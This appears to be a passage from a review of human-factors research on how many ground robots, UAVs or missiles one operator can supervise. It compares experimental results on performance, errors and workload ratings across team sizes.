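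Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Potential scaling effects for asynchronous video in multirobot search*, first tried panoramas with four robots. Operators found about four victims, compared with five using live video, but they switched between robots less. The researchers suspected that four robots were too few to overload anyone and that panoramas might show an advantage with larger teams. They then compared a new group using panoramas with the earlier live-video group. Lewis and colleagues give the average numbers of victims found by the 29 participants:

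| Robots | Live video | Panoramas |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.80 | 5.36 |
| 8 | 7.07 | 5.50 |
| 12 | 4.73 | 4.71 |

The expected advantage of the panorama display at twelve robots did not appear in these counts. *A Novel User-Guided Interface for Robot Search*, by Kosti, Sarne and Kaminka, nonetheless cites the panorama work as showing that such a display does better with many robots.

The equal scores with twelve robots are consistent with navigation being the limit, because both groups had to place every waypoint themselves. They are weak evidence, though, because the panorama display discarded everything the cameras captured between stops, as Brooks and colleagues point out. Looking at pictures in their own time may have helped operators, but the lost pictures may have cancelled the benefit.

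With panoramas, the total barely changed between four and eight robots and then fell slightly, so the sharp peak at eight appeared only with live video. It is unclear how seriously to take this difference. Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling Effects for Streaming Videos vs. Static panorama in Multi-Robot Search*, judged the two groups equally successful at finding victims. Lewis and colleagues report a small advantage for live video with a p-value below .028, but their test statistic gives a p-value of about .07, which would not normally count as significant.

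The accounts also differ on accuracy. Velagapudi, Lee and colleagues found that people located victims more accurately with live video, and Lewis and Sycara report the same. Lewis and colleagues report no difference. If there was a difference, operators with live video may have been more accurate because they could drive closer to a victim before marking it.

### Fetching objects with two to eight robots

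Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, used a different task and more capable robots. Twelve people had eight minutes to fetch objects from a maze with two, four, six or eight simulated robots. The operator dragged a marker to a destination and the robot found its own way there, exploring where the map was incomplete. When the robot reached an object, the operator had to find a given city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for identifying something in video. The robot then had to carry the object out of the maze. When time ran out, the maze "blew up", destroying any robot still inside.

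The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost. With two robots, people collected just under eight objects on average. The average rose by about three objects as teams grew to six robots, then levelled off, even though 22 objects appeared during each session. Teams of six and eight lost significantly more robots than teams of two and four. Operators sometimes misjudged how fast the robots moved or how long the city search would take, and sometimes sent too many robots into the maze near the end.

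Crandall and Cummings concluded that four to six robots worked best, but this depends on their counting a lost robot as one object. If a robot is worth ten objects, even a few extra losses would cancel the gain from a larger team. If the robots are disposable, six or eight would be better than four. The object count also understates the larger teams' performance, because they fetched more objects from deep inside the maze, while smaller teams mostly collected those near the exits.

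*Developing performance metrics for the supervisory control of multiple robots*, which describes the same experiment, gives the average times in each cycle of instructing a robot, leaving it to work and returning to it. Wait time is how long a robot sat idle at its destination before the operator returned. The last two columns follow from these times.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Share of time a robot waits | Robots not waiting |
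|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 s | 22.3 s | 8.7 s | 18% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16.9 s | 36.6 s | 26.9 s | 33% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15.8 s | 44.7 s | 45.0 s | 43% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15.7 s | 52.2 s | 67.6 s | 50% | 4.0 |

Half of an eight-robot team was waiting at any moment. Going from six robots to eight added only about 0.6 of a working robot, which would help explain why the number of objects stopped rising. By the same figures, interactions filled 74% of the operator's time with two robots and 93% with eight, leaving little time to spare.

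Crandall and Cummings used simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have helped next. Operators chose that robot less often as the team grew.

Several participants thought their score depended mostly on how quickly they could find the cities, and people who took longer did tend to score lower (a correlation of about −0.72). Navigation was probably not the main limit, because the robots found their own routes. The time spent finding cities may be why the total levelled off at six robots, even though these robots needed less guidance than the ones in the victim search. They still needed a person for every object, and better route-finding doesn't shorten that work.

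### Predicting one team size from another

Testing every team size is expensive, so Crandall and Cummings checked whether measurements from one size could predict results for the others. Fan-out estimates were poor predictors. The standard formula, NT / IT + 1, gave 2.45 from the two-robot sessions and 4.32 from the eight-robot sessions, but the best team size was between four and six.

The estimates drifted because neglect time more than doubled between the smallest and largest teams, although the robots were the same. With two robots, operators had time to intervene and changed a robot's route whenever it seemed to behave oddly, which ended a period of neglect early. With eight, the destinations were further away and operators mostly let the robots reach them without intervening. A neglect time measured with a small team therefore depends as much on how busy the operator was as on the robot.

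Adding wait time to interaction time in the formula made the estimates much steadier, but they were too low. The times in the table give a fan-out between 1.6 and 1.9 for every team size, yet the actual scores give no reason to choose two robots over four.

Crandall and Cummings made better predictions by simulating the whole mission. They used sessions with one team size to model how a robot performed with and without attention, how operators chose the next robot, and how long the choice took. They then ran the simulation 10,000 times for each prediction about another team size. The predictions followed the real trends in objects collected and robots lost, but were slightly pessimistic. They were least accurate when the measured and predicted team sizes were far apart, especially when the measurements came from two-robot sessions.

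This is a drawback for someone planning a larger team, because small teams are the easiest to test. The simulation also assumed that people would choose robots in the same way whatever the team size, but they did not. The same twelve people supplied both the measurements and the results to be predicted, so the experiment does not show how well the method would work for new operators.

### Where the peak could be

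If the total in the victim search rises to a single peak and then falls, that peak could be anywhere from five to eleven robots, because only four, eight and twelve were tested.

The three measured averages don't show whether an operator with eight robots would find more victims with two fewer or two more. If each robot up to the sixth added 1.2 victims, as the first four did on average, the total would be 7.2 at six robots and could then fall to 7.07 at eight and 4.73 at twelve. If the total instead kept rising after eight at the average rate between four and eight, it would reach about 8.2 at ten robots before falling to 4.73 at twelve. Both curves pass exactly through the three averages.

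Velagapudi and colleagues considered their result consistent with earlier studies that put the limit for direct human control at 8 to 12 robots. It is also consistent with a peak at six. Runs with six and ten robots would have narrowed the possible range considerably. Crandall and Cummings tested team sizes two robots apart, so they could place their best score more precisely, although scores differed little between neighbouring sizes.

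Output per robot is less sensitive to this problem, because it had already fallen by a quarter between four and eight robots. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, cite the victim search and a 2007 experiment by Humphrey, Adams and colleagues as evidence that performance per robot declines smoothly with team size instead of dropping suddenly at a fan-out limit. Kosti and colleagues describe work by Humphrey's group on robots defusing bombs, in which more robots meant a significantly higher workload but also better situation awareness. That gain in awareness is unusual. In the victim search, people got worse at marking positions correctly as their teams grew, a task that required understanding where the robots were and what they were facing.

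### What else changed with team size

Robots in a larger team may also get in one another's way or search the same rooms, which can reduce the gain from each robot even without an operator. In *PA-SaR* (2026), a simulation in which software uses rescue robots to guide victims out of a burning area, the fitted gain from each added pair of robots was 0.76 rescues, then 0.51, 0.26 and 0.01, as the team grew from none to eight. The robots all started at the same entrance, and there were only ten victims to rescue.

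Crowding and a shortage of victims are unlikely to explain most of the fall in performance at twelve robots in the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon experiment. The watchers also had twelve robots in the same building, and they found twice as many victims as the full-task operators. Their robots followed a path that an explorer had driven, so the building had room for twelve robots to search productively.

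Screen space may also have made the full task harder, since twelve live pictures are harder to scan than four and leave less room for each, but it can't be the only reason for the fall. The watchers also had twelve cameras to search, and people using panoramas, who had no live pictures, still found fewer victims with twelve robots than with eight.

Every participant worked with all three team sizes, so practice could have made the measured fall in performance too small or too large, depending on the order. If people went from four robots to eight and then twelve, practice would have helped them most at twelve, and the true fall would be larger than the measured one. Tiredness would have had the opposite effect. Crandall and Cummings varied the order between participants and gave everyone a full practice session first, so practice and tiredness are less likely to explain the plateau they found.

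The number of interruptions is harder to rule out. Each robot needed new waypoints when it reached its last one, so if operators kept every robot moving, twelve robots would need new waypoints about three times as often as four. The watchers neither planned routes nor faced these interruptions, so their better results don't show whether the number of robots or the number of interruptions held the full-task operators back.

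The size of the building and the time available matter too. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* and its successors varied the number of robots but not the building size or the time available. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022), which covers 16 search missions with real robots, includes operators' views on this. One operator thought more robots would not help on a course of that size and might complicate things, but would be useful on a larger course with more branches. Another comment was that about four robots would be the limit for a half-hour mission.

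## Simulated missions with one to sixteen UAVs or missiles

A ground robot that runs out of instructions usually stops, which loses its operator time, but an aircraft keeps moving, so a late instruction can mean a missed target. Between 2003 and 2007, several American research groups measured how people coped with growing numbers of simulated aircraft, from a single UAV to sixteen missiles. Nobody tested that whole range with the same vehicles, and the experiments with many vehicles used ones that needed much less help, so the results cannot be combined into one curve.

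### From one UAV to two

In the early 2000s, the US Army flew its Hunter and Shadow reconnaissance UAVs with teams of four. It intended to combine the pilot's and the camera operator's jobs, and then to give that one person several aircraft. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003), in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, measured what a second UAV would do to such an operator. (The same researchers published the experiment in a journal in 2005, as Dixon, Wickens and Chang.)

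Thirty-six student pilots each flew one mission with a single UAV and another with two. The second UAV had its own screen, joystick and keypad. Both aircraft held their speed and altitude automatically, and there was no wind, so pilots flying by hand only had to twist the joystick to set a heading.

Each mission had ten legs of 10 to 12 kilometres. At the start of a leg, the pilot received the coordinates of a building and a question about the tanks and helicopters around it. They flew there, circled the building and answered the question. On the way, they searched the camera image for one camouflaged bunker, which was hard to see unless they looked straight at it. They also watched four gauges. If a gauge drifted into the red, they had about 30 seconds to report it before it reset.

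Twelve pilots had only these basic controls and displays. Another twelve heard the instructions spoken and got a sound alert when a gauge went into the red. The last twelve had an autopilot that flew straight to the coordinates they typed in. Each pair of figures in the table gives the result for one UAV, then for two.

| Measure | Basic controls | Sound alerts | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunkers found | 57% → 40% | 45% → 28% | 92% → 79% |
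| Gauge failures noticed | 85% → 73% | 92% → 98% | 93% → 83% |
| Time to notice a failure | 7.2 s → 10.9 s | 3.6 s → 3.9 s | 8.3 s → 11.2 s |
| Instructions repeated per leg | 2.9 → 4.2 | 1.8 → 3.1 | 1.5 → 1.9 |

(For two UAVs, the published repeat counts seem to be totals for ten legs, so the table shows a tenth of them.)

Pilots using basic controls strayed from their routes by about the same distance with two aircraft as with one, and their reports on the buildings were no less accurate. Wickens and colleagues think the pilots protected these tasks because they saw them as their main duties. A UAV left alone in still air also kept to its heading, which probably helped.

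Pilots in all three groups were worse at finding bunkers with two UAVs than with one. With basic controls, some bunkers never appeared on camera because the pilot had flown off the direct route, but the share that came into view fell only from 73% with one aircraft to 68% with two. Pilots noticed 76% of the visible bunkers with one aircraft and only 52% with two, so the loss came almost entirely from not looking at the right picture at the right moment.

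The autopilot helped most with the search. It kept the aircraft on the route so the pilot could watch the camera, and pilots with two UAVs on autopilot found a larger share of bunkers than pilots steering one by hand. Still, adding the second UAV reduced the share of bunkers they found by about as many percentage points as it did for the other pilots. Pilots using the autopilot also noticed gauge failures more slowly with two aircraft than with one, but pilots who heard sound alerts responded almost as fast with two. The alerts didn't improve the bunker search, perhaps because glancing at the gauges already took so little time.

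These percentages are shares of the bunkers each aircraft flew past, so they don't show that pilots found more bunkers in total with two aircraft. If each UAV passed ten bunkers, as the design implies, pilots with basic controls found 5.7 with one aircraft and 8.0 with two. With the autopilot, they found 9.2 and 15.8. The second aircraft therefore added about 2 bunkers when pilots steered by hand and between 6 and 7 when they had the autopilot.

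### What a second aircraft takes from the first

Wickens and colleagues used the same data to compare three theories of how people do two things at once. According to single-channel theory, people work on one task at a time, so doing two tasks together takes as long as doing them one after the other. Single-resource theory treats attention as one pool that several tasks can draw on simultaneously. Multiple-resource theory divides that pool, so a listening task interferes less with a visual task than a second visual task would.

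When tasks on the two screens overlapped, pilots with basic controls took longer than the sum of the times they needed for each task alone. They switched back and forth, and each switch apparently added time. With sound alerts, however, pilots who were inspecting a target when a gauge failed on the other aircraft handled both tasks in less than the sum of the two times. There were too few such cases for a statistical test, but the result fits multiple-resource theory better than the other two theories.

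The researchers also tried a simple prediction that assumes all tasks draw on a single pool of effort. They gave each task a demand value and added up the values of everything the pilot was doing. In ordinary flight, steering counted for 1.0, searching for bunkers 0.7 and watching gauges 0.3, for a total of 2.0 per aircraft. An autopilot reduces the steering value to about 0.17, so the total demand is about 2.3 for two aircraft on autopilot, compared with 4.0 for two flown by hand.

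Across the six combinations of equipment and team size, these totals correlated strongly with the number of repeated instructions (0.96) and the share of bunkers found (0.93). They were much worse at predicting how many gauge failures pilots noticed (0.49) and how quickly (0.18), because a simple sum does not account for whether a warning is seen or heard. Each correlation is based on only six points, so even the high ones are only modest evidence that the totals predict performance.

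A more detailed model, run on the Army's workload software IMPRINT, did account for sight and hearing. It correctly predicted that sound alerts would help with gauge failures, but wrongly predicted that pilots would also find more bunkers. Wickens and colleagues suggest that the pilots spent the saved attention on the gauges instead. Such a model can estimate how much attention an aid saves, but not how the operator will use it.

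Effort mattered too. In an earlier experiment with a single UAV, sound alerts had not helped pilots who were busy inspecting a target. This time the researchers offered prizes of $10 and $5 to the best two pilots in each group of six, and the problem largely disappeared. These were separate experiments, so other differences may have contributed. Still, Olsen and Wood also saw fan-out rise when they introduced prizes in their maze races. Both results suggest that unmotivated volunteers have a lower limit than people who are trying hard.

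### From two or three UAVs to four or five

Draper and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory compared two UAVs with four in 2003, using a simulation called MIIIRO. The number of UAVs made a significant difference only in combination with other variables. Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004) followed this up in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, using the same simulation with three and five UAVs.

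These UAVs were more independent than the ones in the Illinois experiment. They followed planned routes across a map, and the software suggested changes. The operator's work was closer to a traffic manager's than a pilot's. Nelson and colleagues recruited 24 Air Force cadets and did not require flight experience. Each cadet had to perform every task perfectly in practice, then completed one eight-minute run with three UAVs and one with five, with the order balanced across the group.

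The cadets had five tasks, in this order of priority:

- identify unknown aircraft by clicking on them and typing a code
- accept or reject the suggested routes, which must not cross a threat zone or another UAV's route
- mark enemy tanks in the pictures that the UAVs sent back
- respond to a warning light within ten seconds by typing a number
- count the military symbols on the map and recall them afterwards.

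| Measure | 3 UAVs | 5 UAVs |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Time to decide on a suggested route | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Enemy tanks correctly marked | 92% | 92% |
| Warning-light tasks completed | 91% | 71% |
| Errors in recalling standard military symbols | 0.8 | 2.4 |

Tank marking was the same with five UAVs as with three. Symbol recall errors roughly tripled, and every other measure got significantly worse. A second group, who saw more picture-like symbols, also made more recall errors with five UAVs. Tank marking alone would therefore not have shown that five UAVs were harder to manage than three.

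The different deadlines may explain much of this. Pictures waited in a queue, so a cadet who got to one late could still mark every tank in it. Cadets had only ten seconds to respond to the warning light, so a late response counted as a miss. Priority is a weaker explanation, because identifying unknown aircraft was the most important task and still took 40% longer with five UAVs.

One experiment found no clear difference between two and four UAVs, and the other found a clear difference between three and five. This may not mean that the difficulty begins at around four or five, because a null result can also come from too few participants or from measures that miss the effect, as the tank score would have done here. Draper and colleagues' report was an unpublished manuscript, and Nelson and colleagues' summary of it gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the differences.

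Nelson and colleagues did not report how many events occurred in each run, so their results don't separate the effect of extra aircraft from that of extra events. Their runs also contained no emergencies, such as a fire on board or a missile strike. They suspected that such emergencies might reduce the sensible number of UAVs per person to two or three, but did not test this.

### The cheapest number of combat UAVs

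Sending more aircraft has its own costs, so a commander cannot decide how many to send from the scores for each task alone. Cummings, Nehme and Crandall (2007), in *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*, related the operator's performance to the cost of the whole mission. In their simulation, combat UAVs attacking enemy air defences flew themselves while the operator made decisions about navigation and targets.

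*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* combined data from people using the simulation with a computer search for low-cost solutions. The cost included fuel and other operating expenses, missed targets, and delays caused by the operator's inefficiency. The model predicted that performance would be best with two to four UAVs and clearly worse beyond about five.

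Cummings, Nehme and Crandall drew one curve for a perfect operator and one for a realistic operator. A perfect operator makes every decision at once, so no aircraft ever waits for one. A realistic operator takes time to decide, gets overloaded and has trouble with communications. These invented figures show how that can change the best team size:

| UAVs | Flying cost | Cost of missed targets | Total, perfect operator | Cost of delays | Total, realistic operator |
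|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 28 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 | 18 | 1 | 19 |
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 15 | 21 |

Mission cost is lowest with five UAVs if the operator is perfect. Five already reach every target, so a sixth only uses more fuel. With a realistic operator, the cost is lowest with three or four UAVs, because beyond that the losses from delays exceed the value of the extra targets.

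The best number also depends on the penalty for a missed target. If that penalty doubles in this example, the realistic operator's best team grows from three or four UAVs to five, even though the operator is no more capable. Five UAVs then give the lowest total penalty, 15, compared with 18 for four. The published range of two to four is therefore specific to the penalties and the number of targets in that mission. It is also a model's prediction, which is weaker evidence than scores from people who flew each team size.

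Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator to an earlier capacity model. This reduced the predicted number of UAVs one operator can control by up to 67%.

### Redlines at eight and twelve combat UAVs

An experiment at Wright State University, also from 2007, found a much higher limit for combat UAVs. Operators supervised simulated UAVs that attacked air defences, as in the cost model. The experiment varied the number of UAVs, their speed, and the difficulty of the attacks. Attacks were more difficult when a target needed several UAVs instead of one. All three variables affected performance and the operators' ratings of their workload.

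The study defined a "redline" as the number of vehicles at which the operator's score stops rising, and located it by fitting the scores with straight lines that join at a bend. Suppose operators score 20 points with four vehicles, 40 with eight, and 51 with both twelve and sixteen. The first two scores fit a line that rises from zero by 5 points per vehicle, and the line is flat at 51 for the last two. The lines meet at 51 / 5 = 10.2 vehicles, so the redline falls between two of the tested numbers. Real scores do not fall exactly on two lines, so a computer finds the bend that leaves the smallest errors.

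For simple attacks, the redline was about 12 UAVs at 900 knots and 8 at 1,500 knots. For complex attacks at 900 knots, it was 8.

At higher speeds, the same number of UAVs reached their targets sooner, so operators had to make decisions more often. If operators could handle only a certain number of attacks per minute, and attacks came in proportion to speed, a limit of 12 UAVs at 900 knots would imply a limit of 12 × 900 / 1,500 = 7.2 at 1,500 knots, which is close to the measured redline of 8. Operators could manage twelve slower UAVs, so they evidently had no fixed limit of eight on how many they could keep track of. The pace of the work seems to have limited them at the higher speed, although faster UAVs also left less time for each decision.

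Olsen and Wood found something similar with maze robots. As the robots' speed rose, operators could keep fewer of them moving. In both cases, the smaller, faster team did not necessarily do less. For example, eight UAVs at 1,500 knots together cover about 11% more distance per hour than twelve at 900 knots.

A redline is a generous limit. It marks the largest team that still improves the score, whatever the extra vehicles cost and however hard the operator has to work. Cummings, Nehme and Crandall charged for fuel and delays, which would favour a smaller team even if the operators and aircraft were the same. (They weren't, so the different ways of defining a limit probably explain only part of the gap between five UAVs and eight or twelve.)

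Fitting straight lines also makes the limit look sharper than it may be. In the fitted model, each UAV up to the redline adds the same amount to the score, and the next adds nothing. If the score levels off gradually, the position of the fitted bend will depend partly on which team sizes the experimenter tested.

### Redirecting eight, twelve or sixteen missiles

The largest teams consisted of missiles. Earlier versions of the US Navy's Tomahawk cruise missile could not change course after launch, but the Navy wanted operators of the newer Tactical Tomahawk to be able to redirect missiles in flight to new targets. In a 2007 study, Cummings and Guerlain tested this in a simulation with 42 Navy personnel, who supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles.

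The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and the operator only decided where they should go. *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (Cummings, 2004) describes the operator's two-screen workstation. One screen showed a map of the missiles and targets, with a time bar for each missile's launch, impact and remaining fuel. The other showed a table of the missiles the operator could still redirect and their possible targets. When the situation changed, the operator had to choose a missile that could reach the new target in time, while following the rules of engagement and orders from superiors.

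With 16 missiles, performance was significantly worse on three separate objective measures, and so was the operators' situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with research on air traffic controllers, whose performance was worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. (They also proposed a warning level for how busy an operator can be, based on utilization.)

The similarity to air traffic control is only suggestive. If performance began to drop somewhere between 12 and 16 missiles and somewhere between 11 and 17 aircraft, the two limits could still be several vehicles apart. The jobs also differ. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft safely separated and leave their missions to the pilots, while the missile operators chose targets and left the flying to software. Still, the comparison shows that people can supervise more than ten vehicles when pilots or software do most of the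 flying.

The operators struggled partly because of how they divided their attention. During the missions, they received questions in a chat window, such as how many missiles would have hit their targets by a certain time. Cummings used the time they took to answer as a measure of spare capacity. Operators answered more slowly when they were redirecting missiles than when they were only monitoring them, and their response times also indicated higher workload as the number of missiles increased.

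The instructors had repeatedly told the operators that chat was the least important task, but many kept answering questions while a missile needed a new target. Cummings classed operators as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after learning that they had to redirect a missile, and these operators had lower overall scores for the speed and accuracy of their decisions. The correlation was only −0.29, which corresponds to less than a tenth of the variation in scores, and Cummings had not planned this analysis in advance. Still, the result suggests that an overloaded operator may not drop the least important task first.

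Cummings reported in 2004 that the accuracy of the chat answers, which were used to measure situation awareness, did not differ significantly with workload, and suspected that the questions were a poor measure or that the chat itself had distracted people. Cummings and Guerlain, who appear to describe the same 42 operators, reported a significant loss of situation awareness with 16 missiles. Both findings could be right if awareness was similar in quiet and busy periods but fell when operators controlled 16 missiles.

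### Which errors grow first

In the smaller teams, operators responded later and neglected side tasks before any drop in the quality of their main work. With a second UAV, the Illinois pilots noticed gauge failures later and overlooked more bunkers, but they navigated and reported as accurately as before. With five UAVs instead of three, the cadets responded later, missed warning lights and remembered fewer symbols, but marked tanks just as well. In the drone-inspection test by Xu and colleagues, pilots' awareness of their drones also dropped before the output per drone did.

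Operators often miss a target because they respond too late. Bunkers left the camera view as the aircraft flew on, so operators missed more of them with only two UAVs. The cadets' pictures stayed in the queue, so their tank scores held up with five. Predicting when an operator will start missing targets therefore requires knowing how long each target remains available as well as the number of vehicles.

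Giving an operator fewer UAVs would not necessarily prevent attacks on the wrong target. Dunlap tested teams of four, six and eight combat UAVs that proposed their own targets for the operator to approve. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* recounts that operators got used to accepting proposals that were usually right, and that they approved more attacks on things that were not targets under higher levels of automation. Too little time may have contributed, but an operator with time to spare can also get used to accepting proposals.

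Lost vehicles are the hardest errors to place in this order. The Illinois and Air Force Academy experiments did not measure them, because any gauge failure the pilot overlooked reset itself and the cadets' UAVs never ran into trouble. Crandall and Cummings found greater losses in larger teams of ground robots, but those robots had a fixed deadline for leaving the maze.

Rare errors may also begin to increase earlier than experiments can show. In Monk and colleagues' NASA simulation, failures to keep a safe distance were too few to establish a trend. If the true failure rates were 1% of conflicts with three aircraft and 2% with five, an experimenter would need roughly 2,300 conflicts at each team size for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Delays happen in nearly every run and can be timed to a fraction of a second, so a small experiment would detect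 an increase in delays first, even if serious errors were increasing just as quickly.

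## How workload ratings follow team size

Workload ratings usually rise with team size, but it is unclear whether each added vehicle raises them by the same amount. In several of the UAV experiments, operators reacted more slowly or neglected side tasks before their main work got worse, and they may also have felt the strain early. However, the experiments give little reason to rely on ratings as an early warning that a team is becoming too large, which would require them to rise predictably with team size and before performance drops.

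### Nineteen studies of robot numbers

*Managing workload in human–robot interaction* (Prewett, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) reviewed 19 studies that compared different numbers of robots or UAVs per operator. Most were laboratory experiments in which the same people worked with every team size. In several studies, operators with more vehicles got more done in total, for example by visiting more waypoints. But they tended to make more targeting and navigation errors and to react to alerts more slowly. Errors and reaction times were best with one vehicle, slightly worse with two, and much worse with four or more.

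Prewett and colleagues suggested that two vehicles might be the best compromise between speed and accuracy. This can't be a general rule, because the 19 studies include very different jobs. In one of them, Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment, the robots found their own way and teams of four to six did better than teams of two.

Of the 19 studies, 11 measured workload. In five of those, operators reported more workload with larger teams. Two found no real difference, and the review's summaries of the other four don't make clear whether workload changed with the number of vehicles.

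Both exceptions are weak evidence that extra robots add no workload. One study compared just one ground robot with two. In the other, people defused bombs with six or nine robots, and the number of bombs rose with the number of robots. Prewett and colleagues list workload in that experiment as similar for both team sizes, but Kosti and colleagues describe what appears to be the same experiment as showing significantly higher workload with more robots.

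A count of significant results doesn't show how much workload rises per robot. In *Development of Principles for Multimodal Displays in Army Human-Robot Operations*, a version of the review written for the US Army, Coovert, Prewett and colleagues (2010) could not calculate an average effect because there were too few studies, the studies defined their measures differently, and many left out the necessary statistics.

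Later reviews have not filled this gap. Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski (2024), in *How Many Robots Is Too Many?*, found 35 non-military studies of one person working with several robots. Of these, 22 measured workload, 18 of them with NASA-TLX, but few looked for the team size at which adding robots stops helping. The reviewers warned that questionnaires such as NASA-TLX seem to be less sensitive to task changes. Their 2025 review, *Mastering a robot workforce*, covers 44 studies and turns the findings into a checklist for designers.

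### Does each robot add the same amount?

In *Multiple robot / single human interaction* (2009), Adams had people search for and move objects with one, two or four ground robots, and measured their workload with NASA-TLX. According to Coovert and colleagues, the results differed only slightly between one robot and two, but perceived workload and efficiency were worse with four. In a 2006 experiment by Chadwick, response times followed a similar pattern, getting slightly worse from one robot to two and markedly worse from two to four.

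Going from two robots to four adds two robots, so it should raise workload more than going from one to two, even if every robot adds the same amount. If each robot adds 6 points on a 100-point scale, the second robot raises the score by 6 points, which a small experiment could easily miss, and the next two raise it by 12, which it might detect. Detecting only the second increase therefore doesn't show that the third and fourth robots are harder to handle than the second. To show that, the second increase would have to be more than twice as large as the first.

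Difficulty ratings rose fairly steadily in an experiment that varied team size in smaller steps. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2024, *From One to Many*) put 15 small robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.6 metres. In each trial, an odd number of robots, from 1 to 15, moved at random while the rest stood still. The participant sat beside the arena and tried to keep the moving robots inside it with a single button, which made them all spin and change direction. Each of the 18 participants completed 24 trials of one, three or five minutes and rated each trial's difficulty on a five-point scale.

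More moving robots made the task feel harder, but of the seven steps between neighbouring numbers of robots, only those from one to three and from seven to nine produced a significant difference. With 18 people and a strict correction for 28 comparisons, the experiment could miss most small steps even if difficulty rose evenly, and which ones it detected may be partly chance. The results therefore don't show that difficulty jumps at nine robots.

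Larger teams also gave participants more occasions to react as well as more robots to watch, since the robots moved at random and a larger number would reach the edge of the arena more often. The single button kept commands simple, which makes the result hard to apply to operators who instruct each robot separately.

Operators also found five-minute trials harder than shorter ones, so a rating from a brief test may understate the workload of a long mission. Kaduk and colleagues suggested that extra robots had a particularly strong effect in the longest trials, but their test for this was not significant (p = 0.15).

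Participants felt that time passed more slowly with one moving robot than with any larger number, and they were less absorbed in the task than with most larger numbers. More robots made them feel more alert or agitated but did not make the trials significantly less pleasant. The lowest workload is therefore not necessarily the best, since an operator with very little to do may get bored.

An earlier experiment found a stronger effect on the sense of time. Kaduk, Cavdan and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Human-Swarm Interaction on Subjective Time Perception*, reported that time seemed to pass faster with larger swarms and more slowly when the robots were slower. The conditions were 1, 5 or 15 robots moving at 0.04 or 0.2 metres per second, according to *Does time fly when working with robots?* from CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. The number of robots also affected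 people's estimates of how long a trial had lasted, which it did not do in the 2024 experiment. One difference between the experiments is that all 15 robots were always in view in 2024, even when most of them stood still.

If larger teams really do make time seem shorter, operators might leave a vehicle unattended for longer than they realise. Neither experiment tested this.

### Workload as an early warning

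Workload ratings can serve as a warning only if they rise at a smaller team size than the one at which results get worse. In a 2008 experiment summarised by Prewett and colleagues, operators with three vehicles made no more targeting errors than operators with one, but they reported more workload and worked less efficiently. The ratings would have alerted someone who was counting only errors, but they rose at the same team size at which efficiency fell, not before.

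Adams's experiment also can't show whether workload or efficiency worsened first, because both got worse somewhere between two robots and four. A test with three robots might have shown the order. Many of the reviewed studies have the same limitation because they compared only two or three team sizes, often doubling the team each time.

In one study, performance may have dropped without a rise in workload ratings. Galster, Knott and Brown (2006) gave operators four, six or eight UAVs and varied the number of targets to process. Operators were more accurate and reacted faster with four UAVs than with six or eight. But the two 2010 reviews report a workload difference only between runs with few targets and runs with many. The ratings seem to have followed the number of targets, while performance also depended on the number of vehicles.

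NASA-TLX is also not fully independent of performance, because one of its six scales asks people how well they think they did. Part of a high score may reflect that the operator noticed things going badly.

Even a rating that rises perfectly steadily doesn't reveal where total performance peaks. Workload reflects how much the job demands, while the total depends on what the operator's effort achieves. In this invented example, each robot adds 5 points of workload, and each robot's output falls by 0.1 targets for every robot in the team:

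| Robots | Workload (out of 100) | Targets per robot | Total targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 60 | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 70 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 12 | 80 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| 16 | 100 | 0.4 | 6.4 |

The total peaks at ten robots, but workload rises by the same 5 points per robot before and after the peak. The best team size in this example has a workload score of 70, but that score would be different with another task or display. In the victim search by the Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon researchers, workload was also still rising at twelve robots, although the number of victims found peaked at eight.

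A team size can also have a low workload rating and still perform poorly. In the example, four robots find as many targets as sixteen with much less operator effort, but both teams find far fewer than ten robots would. Choosing a team size requires comparing the extra workload with the extra output. Going from four robots to eight raises the rating by 20 points and adds 3.2 targets to the total, while going from eight to twelve raises the rating by another 20 points and adds no targets.

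Ratings may also stop rising because operators lower their standards. The pilots in Xu and colleagues' study did less for each drone when they had fifteen. An operator who gives up on some vehicles may report a manageable workload while those vehicles achieve little.

### When vehicles join or leave during a mission

Most experiments keep team size fixed throughout a run, but in real missions robots break down, leave for other jobs or arrive as reinforcements. In 2026, Hunt and colleagues ran two online studies, with 34 people in total, to test whether workload depends on the previous team size as well as the current one.

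Participants watched seven-second clips of simulated drones flying across a map as a flock. The drones had four colours, and one vanished between two and four seconds into the clip. When the clip ended, participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. The researchers used this task to measure how well people kept track of many moving objects, not to simulate a realistic drone failure, which software could often detect.

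In the first study, 16 people saw between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people saw between 8 and 24, with changes of up to 16. The researchers compared clips that followed a change with clips that showed the same number of drones but followed no change. For example, they compared twelve drones after ten with twelve after twelve.

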